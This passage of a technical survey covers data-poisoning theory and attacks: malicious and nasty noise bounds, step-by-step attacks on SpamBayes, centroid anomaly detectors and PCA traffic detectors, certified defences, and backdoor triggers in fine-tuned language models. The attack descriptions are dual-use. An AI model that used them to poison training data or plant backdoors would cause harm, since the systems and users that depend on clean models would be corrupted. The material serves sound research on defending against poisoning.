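Lists of conditions are harder to learn with malicious noise. With 20 features, a learner that uses only legitimate messages, as the deletion method does, cannot tolerate a noise rate of ε/19, or about 0.26% for ε = 5%. The adversary can make one kind of spam about as common among the supposedly legitimate messages as each of 19 rare kinds of genuine mail. These 19 kinds have a total probability of ε, so matching one of them takes a rate of only about ε/19. Valiant's 1985 algorithm comes within a constant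 factor of this limit. Learners that also use spam examples can do better, but Kearns and Li gave evidence that efficient ones may not get close to ε. An efficient learner that got close to ε and returned its hypothesis as a list of conditions would improve on the best method then known for the set cover optimisation problem.

Kearns and Li also found a general way to make an efficient learner more robust. Suppose a learner needs m clean examples to reach an error somewhat below the target. If η is well below 1/m, a batch of m examples will probably contain no false ones, and the learner will work unchanged. Kearns and Li raised the tolerable rate to about log(m)/m by running the learner on many separate batches. For m = 1,000, that is about 0.7% instead of 0.1%. At 0.7%, only about one batch in a thousand is entirely clean, but the algorithm needs only one good hypothesis. It tests all the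 hypotheses on further examples and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. These examples also contain errors, but too few to make a bad hypothesis look better than a good one.

Much later work concerns halfspaces, which are rules that give each feature a weight and compare the weighted sum with a threshold. With d features, Kearns and Li's general method tolerates a noise rate of about (ε/d)·log(d/ε), which shrinks as features are added. Researchers improved on this by making assumptions about the clean data. In 2009 Klivans, Long and Servedio removed most of the dependence on d for data spread evenly over a ball, and Awasthi, Balcan and Long later reached a rate of order ε for a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. Shen's 2025 algorithm tolerates a constant rate, however small ε is, if the clean data also lie some distance from the boundary between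 the classes. This does not contradict the limit of ε/(1+ε), which applies to learners that must work for every distribution. Shen's assumptions rule out rare inputs whose labels cannot be inferred from the other clean examples.

### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, the adversary can replace only a randomly chosen subset of the clean examples. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999; full version 2002) removed this restriction by letting the adversary see the whole clean sample and then choose which examples to corrupt, up to a share of about η.

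This roughly doubles the damage. Suppose the adversary controls 1% of 10,000 examples. A malicious adversary can add about 100 false examples of v, enough to cancel out about 100 clean ones, so v can make up about 1% of the clean data. A nasty adversary can choose an input that makes up 2% of the data, or about 200 examples, and change the labels of 100 of them, leaving about 100 with each label. The forced error for a fixed hypothesis is therefore 2η instead of η/(1 − η). Similarly, in robust statistics, an adversary who can delete clean data can bias the median nearly twice as much as one who can only add data.

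Blanc's 2026 paper also determined the best possible errors for randomised hypotheses under nasty noise. These errors depend on whether the learner knows the clean distribution of inputs. The table gives the errors that remain with unlimited data.

| Adversary | Fixed hypothesis | Randomised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | ½·η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty, clean distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η |
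| Nasty, clean distribution known | 2η | η |

For learners with unlimited computing time, nasty noise is worse than malicious noise by a factor of between two and three at small η. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that whether the gap is larger for efficient learners depends on whether they have to work for every distribution.

If it does, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently with malicious noise at rate η can also be learned efficiently with nasty noise at the same rate. An error of ε under malicious noise becomes about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Substituting the best malicious error for a fixed hypothesis, η/(1 − η), gives 2η, so the conversion loses almost nothing.

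The result is very different if the learner has to work for only one known distribution. Assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography, Blanc and colleagues constructed classes of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn despite malicious noise at some rate, but that no efficient algorithm can learn even to 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The same is possible with any larger factor in place of a thousand. In these constructions, the successful learner uses inputs that appear with both labels. The adversary must have produced at least one of the two contradictory examples, which reveals something about its behaviour. For algorithms that ignore such pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate.

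These classes are artificial, and the gap is in running time rather than the amount of data. Malicious noise is the better model for an attacker who can only add web pages to a corpus.

### The error is an average over clean inputs

All these theorems measure error as an average over D, the distribution of clean inputs. With k bad examples among n, the forced error η/(1 − η) becomes k/(n − k). An attacker who controls 1% of the data forces an average error of about 1% at every n. An attacker with 100 examples forces about 1% when n is 10,000, but only 0.01% when n is a million and 0.0001% when n is 100 million. The average error that a fixed number of bad examples can force therefore approaches zero as n grows.

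This holds for a learner that minimises disagreements or one with a similar guarantee. It doesn't protect the deletion method, which a single false message can ruin at any n. It also doesn't show that neural network training has such a guarantee.

A fixed number of bad examples can also remain important relative to the learner's ordinary error as the training set grows. With clean data, a learner needs at least about d/ε examples, so its error after n examples is typically of order d/n. Adding k bad examples forces an error of about k/n, which shrinks at the same rate. If a filter has d = 20, then 100 bad examples could multiply its error several times over, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. A fixed number of bad examples matters less for the median as n grows, because the median's sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n.

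A filter with a small average error can also fail completely on some inputs. Suppose the supplier's invoices occur 100 times in a million clean messages. An attacker with 100 false examples can make the invoices' correct label impossible to determine, and the filter may then send every invoice to the spam folder. Its average error rises by only 0.01 percentage points. As the training set grows, the attacker will need more false examples if the invoices keep the same share of the mail, but 100 will still be enough if the number of invoices stays at 100.

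PAC learning treats mistakes on rare inputs as harmless. Kearns and Li defended this by arguing that such inputs contribute negligible error, which is reasonable if the errors in the training data come from faulty equipment. But an attacker may care about just one of these inputs, so guarantees about a learner's prediction at a chosen test point under attack need a different definition of error. A backdoor trigger may be an input that the clean distribution never produces. Such an input has probability zero, so a model could give the attacker's answer to it every time and still have a PAC error of zero.

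## Poisoning bounds for spam filters and anomaly detectors, 2004 to 2012

Malicious-noise theory covers every possible distribution of inputs, so it is little help in estimating how much damage a particular spam filter would suffer. In the mid-2000s, computer security researchers began to study specific programs that retrain on incoming mail or network traffic. Like the theorists, they usually let the attacker control a share of the data. They sometimes counted the attacker's examples instead, because security engineers often measure an attack by the work it takes, but most of those counts grow in proportion to the amount of clean data.

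### Causative attacks

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) called an attack causative if it changes what a system learns by influencing its training data, so all data poisoning is causative. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes. They also separated integrity attacks, which get something harmful past a detector, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Either kind can be targeted at a few inputs or indiscriminate. Flooding SpamBayes with dictionary words is an indiscriminate availability attack, and getting the filter to block a rival's bid is a targeted one.

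Barreno and colleagues named Kearns and Li's work as the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning with an adversary, and cited its limit of ε/(1+ε) on the attacker's share. A later survey, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), described the fraction of training data that an attacker controls as an important limitation to consider, and recommended the breakdown point as a way to compare learning methods. David Wagner had already brought robust statistics into security research in 2004, when he pointed out that sensor networks often combine readings by methods, such as the mean, that a few false readings can corrupt.

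In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) objected that the malicious-noise results had no connection to the algorithms then in use. They also thought experiments could not provide guarantees, because an attacker may try something that no experimenter tried. They concluded that researchers should prove bounds for specific attacks on specific algorithms.

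### Dragging a detector towards a target

One simple anomaly detector represents each network request as a point in a high-dimensional space and draws a sphere of fixed radius R centred on the mean of the training points. It raises an alarm for any new point outside the sphere. The detector keeps learning from new points, but only from those it has accepted as normal.

This last rule makes the detector discard extreme values, so an attacker can't ruin its mean with a single one, as they could with an ordinary mean. To make the detector accept a particular harmful request that lies outside the sphere, the attacker has to move the sphere gradually. The best strategy is to place a false point on the sphere's surface, on the line from the centre to the request. The detector accepts the point and recomputes the mean, which moves the sphere slightly towards the request, and the attacker repeats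 the step.

If the centre c is the mean of j points, adding a point x moves it to

c + (x − c)/(j + 1).

A false point at distance R therefore moves the centre by R/(j + 1). Suppose the detector starts with n₀ clean points, receives no more of them and never discards anything. Then k false points move the centre by

R × [1/(n₀ + 1) + 1/(n₀ + 2) + … + 1/(n₀ + k)],

which is at most R × ln(1 + k/n₀). Let s be the distance that the attacker needs to move the centre, measured in radii. The number of false points must satisfy

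k ≥ n₀(eˢ − 1).

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph proved this bound in 2006, and the derivation above follows a shorter proof by Kloft and Laskov. The number of false points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move, because the detector keeps the false points in its training data and each one makes the centre harder to move. An attacker needs at least 1.7 false points per clean point to move the centre by one radius, and at least 19 to move it by three.

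Barreno and colleagues also gave a bound for a detector that starts with no clean data and retrains in T rounds. To move the sphere a distance of s radii, the attacker needs at least ((T − 1)/(T − s))^(T − 1) points. For three radii, this is 27 points in four rounds and about 10 in ten rounds, and it never falls below e², or about 7.4. An attacker with more rounds needs fewer points because the detector accepts points farther out each time the sphere moves.

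With clean data, the bound on k is equivalent to a bound on the share. The attacker's share of the final data is k/(n₀ + k), and substituting the bound gives

η ≥ 1 − e⁻ˢ.

The formula no longer includes the amount of clean data, so poisoned points must always make up at least 39% of the final data to move the centre by half a radius. For a detector with 1,000 clean points, that is 649 poisoned points. The same 649 would move the centre of a detector with a million clean points by only 0.0006 radii.

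### Detectors that forget old data

Kloft and Laskov considered unlimited memory unrealistic. Network traffic changes with the time of day and as people install new software, and a detector that gives every past request equal weight adapts ever more slowly. They studied detectors that keep a window of w points and drop one whenever they accept another. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the detector subtracts one copy of the current mean, so the new centre is

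c + (x − c)/w.

Each false point now moves the centre by R/w, however many came before it. If no clean traffic arrives during the attack, k false points produce a displacement of exactly s = k/w. The number of false points the attacker needs therefore grows linearly with distance instead of exponentially. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average. Dropping the stored point closest to the new one keeps the remaining data diverse, but in simulations the attack on this rule also advanced at a steady rate, and in high dimensions it was faster than the attack on the simpler rule.

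The table shows how many false points an attacker needs if no clean traffic arrives during the attack. The first three columns of results are for a detector that never discards old data.

| Distance to move, in radii | 1,000 clean points at the start | 1,000,000 clean points at the start | Share of the final data | Window of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 105,171 | 9.5% | 100 |
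| 0.5 | 649 | 648,721 | 39% | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,718,282 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 6,389,056 | 86% | 2,000 |

Exponential growth gives little protection over short distances, which may be all that real attacks need to cover. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code) and found that they lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere. To cover 0.179 radii, an attacker needs 196 false points if the detector remembers all of its 1,000 initial points, and 179 if it has a window of 1,000. In a test on a detector with 250 training requests, which dropped the closest stored point each time it added a new one, the attacks succeeded after about 5 to 88 replacements, equal to between 2% and 35% of the training set's size.

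A window also changes the relevant n from the total number of examples processed to the number the detector keeps. Suppose a server has handled ten million requests and its detector keeps 1,000. A burst of 179 false requests, with no clean ones in between, moves the centre by 0.179 radii, just as it would have in the server's first week. The number of false requests needed therefore stays constant as the total grows, though they still make up about a sixth of the window. Kloft and Laskov suggested a large window as a compromise. The attacker then needs proportionally more false requests, but the detector adapts more slowly to genuine changes.

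### The limit when clean traffic keeps arriving

In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also used a second model, in which each new request comes from the attacker with probability η and is otherwise clean. They considered a fixed attacker share natural in security applications, since an attacker may find it hard to exceed a certain proportion of normal traffic.

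The clean requests pull the centre back. Let s again be the displacement in radii, and assume that clean requests lie, on average, at the original centre. A false point moves the centre forward by 1/w, and a clean one moves it back by s/w on average. The expected change per request is therefore

[η − (1 − η)s]/w.

At the start s is zero, so nothing opposes the attacker. The backward pull strengthens as the centre moves, and progress stops when η = (1 − η)s, which gives

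s = η/(1 − η).

The expected displacement after i requests is

η/(1 − η) × [1 − (1 − (1 − η)/w)ⁱ],

which approaches the limit without exceeding it. The variance around this value approaches zero as the window and the number of requests grow. An attacker whose target lies well beyond the limit will almost certainly fail, however long the attack continues.

The same expression gives the smallest error that a learner with a fixed hypothesis can guarantee under malicious noise. In both cases, the expression equals the ratio of false to clean examples.

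For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a detector with a window of 1,000, the displacement limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. The expected displacement is 0.032 after 1,000 requests (about 50 of them false), 0.052 after 5,000, and still below 0.053 after a million. The closest of the 20 exploits is at 0.058 radii, slightly beyond the limit. A displacement of s requires a traffic share of η = s/(1 + s), so the attacker would need 5.5% of the traffic for that exploit and 15.2% for the most distant one.

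Kloft and Laskov checked these predictions with web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute and exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security. For the most distant exploit, a simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the closest, the attacker failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

Enlarging the window slows an attacker who holds a constant share of the traffic but does not reduce the final displacement. More clean traffic reduces that displacement if the attacker sends a constant number of requests. For example, 250 false requests spread evenly among a million give a share of 0.025% and a limit of 0.00025 radii. Sending them in a burst would temporarily raise the share, so an operator relying on this bound needs to know the attacker's largest share over a period comparable to the window, as well as the average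 over a year.

How hard it is to supply the required share depends on the site's traffic. The institute's recording contained 145,069 requests, or about 14,500 a day. An attacker must send at least s false requests per clean one, which at that rate is roughly 840 a day for the closest exploit and 2,600 for the most distant. One computer could easily send that many. On a site with 100 million clean requests a day, the attacker would have to send about 6 million and 18 million, respectively. Kloft and Laskov expected such an attack to be impractical on highly visible sites.

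The derivation assumes that the detector accepts every clean request. As the sphere moves, however, some clean requests fall outside it. The detector rejects them and loses their backward pull, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov proposed returning the detector to a safe state whenever its false-alarm rate exceeds a threshold α. If the clean data are also symmetric along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement is at most

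(η + α(1 − η))/((1 − η)(1 − α)).

At η = 5% and α = 0.5%, this raises the limit from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. They found that a threshold of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation on their data.

### Attacking SpamBayes with 1% of the mail

Nelson and colleagues measured the attacker's contribution as a share of the training messages, testing dictionary attacks at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The attacker could write any message body but could not choose the headers. At 1%, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify over a third of legitimate mail.

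The 2010 survey by Barreno and colleagues includes a similar test at the same share but on a smaller scale, with attack messages making up 1% of each inbox, or about ten in 1,000. Under the Usenet version of the attack, the filter sent 24% of legitimate mail to the spam folder and classified another 29% as unsure. Without an attack, it had classified 97% of legitimate mail correctly. Ten messages in 1,000 therefore did serious damage, as 101 had done in 10,000. This fits the view that the share matters, but the comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples and procedures.

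SpamBayes's scoring formula explains why the share matters for common words. Let a be the share of spam messages that contain a word and b the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw spam score is

a/(a + b).

Suppose half of 10,000 clean messages are spam, and a word occurs in 0.1% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail. Its spam score is 0.09, so the word is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. Adding 101 spam messages that contain the word raises its frequency in spam to about 2.1% and its score to 0.67. With a million clean messages, the same 101 attack messages would raise the score only to 0.11, and the attacker would need about 10,100 to reach 0.67. A dictionary attack with a fixed number of messages would therefore fail if the organisation collected enough mail.

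A targeted attack that relies on rare words can keep much of its effect as the training set grows, unlike one that relies on common words. Suppose a supplier's name occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam, and an attacker sends 100 spam messages that contain it. The name's score rises to about 0.95, whether those five are among 10,000 clean messages or a million. However, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message, so a poisoned name may not outweigh the rest.

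In the survey's small inboxes, about ten targeted messages were already very effective. Even when the attacker guessed just half of the words in each target message, the filter classified only 6% of the targets as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, called Reject On Negative Impact, that measures the effect of each new message before accepting it for training. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their accuracy on 50 others. The new message is nearly 5% of this tiny training set, so it can do measurable harm even if its effect would be invisible among 10,000 messages. On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

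A later version of the defence, which trained on 100 messages at a time, also caught every dictionary message, but it caught only 7% to 25% of the messages in targeted attacks, depending on how many of the target's words the attacker had guessed. This was probably because the test messages seldom resembled the targeted message, so the damage did not appear in the measured accuracy.

### Adding traffic to a backbone network

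In network monitoring, the attacker's budget can be measured as a volume of traffic. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector monitors traffic volume on every link of a large network. It treats variation along the main directions as normal and raises an alarm when there is too much variation outside them. On Abilene, an American research network, four directions captured most of the variance.

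The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route. During the previous week, while the detector is collecting training data, the attacker adds irregular bursts of extra traffic, which the researchers called chaff, to the same route. The chaff increases the variance of the route's traffic, so PCA treats large swings there as normal and the detector may miss the flood.

An attacker who knows nothing about current traffic adds a fixed amount of junk traffic, called chaff, at random times. A better-informed attacker adds chaff when the link is already busy, which increases the variance more efficiently. Rubinstein and colleagues found that small amounts of chaff could compromise the detector and that moderate amounts brought it close to random guessing. Their Boiling Frog attack increased the chaff slowly over several weeks. The detector then missed as many floods as it did under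 the faster attacks, with far less added traffic.

Whether a constant number of bursts still works with more data depends on their size. Suppose the detector divides the week into 2,016 five-minute intervals, and the attacker adds chaff of volume c in 200 of them, chosen at random. The added variance is

η(1 − η)c²,

or about 0.09c². If the detector trained on a whole year, 200 such bursts would add only about 0.002c². The attacker could restore the original effect by making each burst about seven times as large. In general, a constant number of bursts has to grow in size as √n, and so does the total volume of chaff. If the size stays fixed, the attacker needs a constant share of the intervals.

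The attack with growing bursts resembles the corruption of a mean by one extreme value, since a single observation can raise the variance without limit. In practice the capacity of the link limits the size of a burst, and the operator removes detected anomalies before retraining, so very large bursts may never enter the training data. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of observations from their median. A few bursts barely affect this measure, however large they are.

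### Why a share suited these systems

The attackers in these studies could add to a stream of data but could not edit what the defender already had. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) describes this as the usual situation and gives the example of online malware collections that anyone can add to. If an organisation receives 1,980 clean messages a day and an attacker sends 20, the attacker's messages make up 1% of the mail, whether it is collected for a day or a year. A share describes this attacker well because collecting data for longer increases the number of poisoned messages and the total in proportion. It describes the attacker less well if the organisation starts to receive ten times as much clean mail, because the same 20 messages a day then make up about 0.1%.

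Regular retraining also kept the data sets small. The experiments described above trained detectors on 250 or 1,000 requests and filters on about 1,000 or 10,000 messages. At these sizes, 1% is at most about 100 examples, so the researchers had little practical reason to ask whether an attack required a certain share of the training data or a certain number of examples.

In most of these attacks, clean data also directly counteract the poison. Legitimate mail that contains a common word lowers that word's spam score, and every clean request pulls a detector's centre back. This happens even in targeted attacks. Each attack on the centroid detector aimed to get one exploit accepted, but it could succeed only by moving an average to which every clean request contributed.

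Some attacks from the same period can work however much harmless data the defender collects. The survey by Barreno and colleagues describes one by James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song on Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise malicious software from features that its samples had in common. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample in the training data. The program learns to treat these features as a necessary part of the attack, so it misses later copies that lack them. Only a malicious sample without the false features could correct the mistake, so collecting more harmless traffic does not help if the attacker is the only source of malicious samples.

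## Guarantees against poisoning, stated as a share or as a number

Kloft and Laskov proved their bounds for particular attacks on one kind of detector. Other researchers looked for guarantees against every attack up to a given size. Some of these guarantees state the limit as the attacker's share of the data, and others as the number of examples the attacker may change. A limit stated as a number can mislead, because it may still grow in proportion to the training set.

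### Bounding the damage from a fixed share

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a developer who discards outliers and then trains a classifier on the remaining data. The attacker knows the clean data and the developer's method, and can add false examples up to a fixed share of the number of clean ones. The attacker wants to make the classifier worse overall, so the paper bounds its average loss on clean inputs, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

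Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the clean and false examples together. Since loss is never negative, that model's loss on the clean examples alone can't exceed this total. The total in turn can't exceed what any other model would score if every false example sat where that model does worst. So any model at all supplies an upper bound:

(average loss on clean data) + k/(n − k) × (largest loss on any example that passes the filter).

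An algorithm searches for the model with the smallest bound by alternately finding the worst example for the current model and adjusting the model to fit that example. Together, these examples form a strong attack, so the developer can compare the bound with damage an attacker could actually do.

The factor k/(n − k) equals η/(1 − η), the same factor as under malicious noise. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data, and the filter removes every example with a loss above 1. If there are 3% as many false examples as clean ones, the bound is 0.05, both for 300 false examples alongside 10,000 clean ones and for 30,000 alongside a million. With 300 false examples alongside a million clean ones, the bound is 0.0203.

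Steinhardt and colleagues certified an error of at most 7% on 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with false examples equal to 30% of the clean ones (η ≈ 23%). Their best attack reached 4%. The guarantee assumed a filter that knew the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error to 40%. Reviews from the film site IMDB were easier to attack, probably because they had almost 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, that an attacker could exploit. False reviews equal to 3% of the clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%, even when the filter knew the true centres.

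The bound is approximate because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that the filter removes little important data. Computing it requires clean data, so it is a way to test a defence before deployment. It holds only for convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

### One changed example, one changed vote

A certificate proves that a particular prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed at most a stated amount of the training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) showed how to certify the predictions of neural networks by splitting the training data into disjoint parts, training one model on each, and taking a vote among the models. An example's part depends only on its own content (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding or removing one example doesn't move any others. Each addition or removal therefore affects only one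 part, and changes at most one vote.

Suppose a developer splits 10,200 messages into 51 parts of about 200 and trains a spam filter on each. For a new message, 39 filters vote "legitimate" and 12 vote "spam", a gap of 27. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two. After 13 changes the count is 26 to 25 and the message still gets through, but a fourteenth would reverse the result. The certificate is therefore 13, half the gap rounded down. (With an even number of parts, it may be one lower because of ties.) Altering an existing message amounts to removing one and adding another, which may affect two parts, so the certificate covers only six alterations.

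The developer doesn't need clean data to compute this. If up to 13 of the 10,200 messages are already false additions, the vote still gives the answer that the clean messages would have given.

A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so the developer wants many parts. But more parts means fewer examples in each, which makes the models weaker. The developer faces the same choice when the training set grows. With 1,020,000 messages and still 51 parts, each filter learns from 20,000 messages, but no certificate can exceed 25. If the developer instead keeps 200 messages in each part, there are 5,100 filters. If the filters' votes split in the same proportion as before, 3,900 to 1,200, the certificate is about 1,350. That is 0.13% of the data, the same share as with 51 filters on the smaller training set. The certificate is a number of examples, but when the parts stay the same size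 and the votes split in the same proportion, that number grows in step with the training set.

### Certified counts in practice

Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classification. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) report the newest certified counts for language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters to call the right software tool, and certified that an attacker could not make it issue a different valid call. The table gives the median certificate in each test, counted in additions and removals.

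| Task | Training examples | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 96% | 448 | 0.75% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 509 | 0.85% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89% | 20 | 0.05% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70% | 9 | 0.02% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 56% | 5 | 0.01% |
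| Tool calls | 50,000 | 500 | 67% | 249 | 0.5% |

A model trained on 20 digits is right only half the time, but 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. The photographs need more examples per model, so splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

In the tool-calling test, 249 is almost the maximum with 500 parts, so the models must have been nearly unanimous for the median request. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. When Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference judgements into just 20 parts, they could certify against at most nine changes. The vote did much better than this guarantee against an actual attack. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the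 attack succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and less than 6% of the time on the ensembles.

Vote certificates are cautious because they assume that one false example gives the attacker full control of a model. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption for attackers who change only labels. They used a mathematical description of very wide networks to calculate how many labels an attacker must change to turn each model's vote. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes certified was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts analysed this way than with 1,000 parts under the old assumption.

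Another family of methods trains each model on a random sample of the data, often with added noise. If 1% of the training data is poisoned, a sample of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including no poison; at 0.1%, the chance is 90%. These chances hardly depend on the size of the full training set. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses such a method to give a guarantee against an attacker who poisons training images and also adds a trigger to the test image. With 2% of the images of 1s and 7s poisoned, more than 45% of test predictions were both correct and certified. However, the attacker could make only small changes to each image, and the method needed 10,000 models.

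Partition-and-vote certificates can also cover backdoors with triggers of any size. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this holds if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data and the vote on the triggered input has a wide enough margin.

### An attacker who knows the test input

Certificates are computed one prediction at a time. Learning theorists asked what share of all predictions an attacker can spoil when the attacker sees each test input before choosing the poison. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) answers this for the case where some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly, a case that Chornomaz and colleagues later extended. The attacker may replace a share η of the training examples, and the error is the probability that the attacker can make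 the learner get a test input from the clean distribution wrong.

The smallest achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way.

The factor d appears because the attacker can use every change against a single input. Suppose d = 20 and there are 20 rare kinds of message, each making up 0.1% of the mail, with labels that reveal nothing about one another. In a training set of 100,000, each kind occurs about 100 times, and an attacker with η = 0.1% can change 100 examples. If the attacker sees that the test message is of a rare kind, they can relabel about 50 examples of that kind. This leaves equal numbers of each label, so the learner can only guess. The 20 kinds make up 2% of the mail, so the error is about 1%. If the attacker had to choose the poison before seeing the test message, the same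 100 changes would spoil only two kinds, or 0.2% of the mail.

Hanneke and colleagues also used a partition and a vote, with about 7ηn parts, to show that a learner can achieve an error of order dη. In the example, that is 700 parts of about 143 messages. The attacker can spoil at most 100 of the 700 models but needs 350 wrong votes, so at least 250 unpoisoned models must also be wrong. A good learner's average error after training on 143 clean examples is of order d/143, or 7dη. Inputs that at least 250 of the 700 models get wrong can be at most 2.8 times as common as that average error, so the error of the vote is also of order dη. The constants in the two halves of the proof differ widely, so the formula describes how the error grows but not its exact size.

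Neither half depends on n if η is fixed. If k is fixed instead, the error is of order dk/n and again approaches zero as n grows.

Noisy labels complicate this. Suppose a kind of message is spam half the time. Among n examples, one label will typically be ahead by about √n through chance. An attacker who knows the correct label of the test message can change roughly √n labels so that the majority are wrong. A learner that follows the majority will then be wrong almost every time, whereas the best possible error without an attack is 50%. As Chornomaz and colleagues explain, every deterministic learner has the same weakness, so an attack can succeed with a share of the data that shrinks as n grows. Their randomised learner avoids the problem by changing its probabilities gradually as the evidence changes, which limits the extra error to about √(dη). They also proved that more data does not remove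 this error. For any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which an attacker can force an extra error of that order at infinitely many sample sizes.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A bound averaged over test inputs doesn't show how much they differ. For example, a handwritten 1 is easier to recognise than an 8, and probably harder to attack. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) therefore proposed a separate limit for each input. Let m be the smallest number of clean examples from which any learner can usually get that input right. They conjectured that, with n training examples, no defence can tolerate more than n/m poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. The lethal dose is therefore about 1/m of the training set.

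Intuitively, a learner needs m clean examples to learn the case. If k is about n/m, a random selection of m examples will contain one poisoned example on average, so there is no guarantee that the selection is clean.

Wang and colleagues proved the relationship in several simple settings. In one, each input has its own label, which the learner can only memorise. If there are 1,000 equally common inputs, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to see a particular one. In a training set of a million, that input occurs about 1,000 times, and the attacker has to change on the order of 1,000 examples. In another setting, the classes form bell-shaped clusters, and inputs almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres need more clean examples and tolerate less poison. Wang and colleagues did not prove the general conjecture. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning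 Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that averaging the tolerable number of poisoned examples over test inputs extends the conjecture to aggregate harm.

If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is close to the best possible defence. Splitting the data into parts of about m examples gives n/m models, each usually right, and the certified number of changes is a constant fraction of n/m. The developer can then raise that number by finding a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which trains a model on varied copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the augmented models matched the old accuracy with half the data, and the certified number of changes roughly doubled. On traffic signs, they needed between a quarter and a third of the data, and the certified number more than tripled.

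### The apparent contradiction with language models

In these theories, a good learner can tolerate more poison when it has more clean data. If m is 200, the conjectured limit rises from about 5 poisoned examples at n = 1,000 to about 500 at n = 100,000. The constant factor is unknown, but the hundredfold increase doesn't depend on it. Yet in one set of fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% at both sizes.

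The theory would predict these experiments only if several premises held, including that the test input comes from the clean distribution. The dη bound, like PAC error, excludes mistakes on inputs that never appear in clean data. The Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns individual inputs, so this objection does not rule it out.

The theories also describe the best available learner, whereas developers of language models normally train one model on all the data. The proofs do not show that this ordinary training tolerates dη or n/m. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very small network and finds that its ability to learn new features makes a backdoor easier to create. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, a model with fixed features needs a trigger ten times as strong, while one that learns features needs a trigger only about three times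 as strong. The paper counts the result of Hanneke and colleagues among estimates that assume fixed features, although that result's lower bound applies to every learner. Feature learning may explain part of the discrepancy, but a smaller share still requires a stronger trigger in this model, so feature learning does not by itself explain a constant number of poisoned examples.

The remaining premise is that additional clean data include more examples relevant to the case. In the memorisation problem, a larger training set helps because the input in question keeps appearing at the same rate. A million extra examples of other inputs would leave the attacker's task unchanged. The n/m limit likewise requires that some finite number of clean examples be enough to determine the right answer, and ordinary text may contain no examples of how a model should respond to an attacker's trigger.

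## Why a backdoor trigger escapes the bounds on the share

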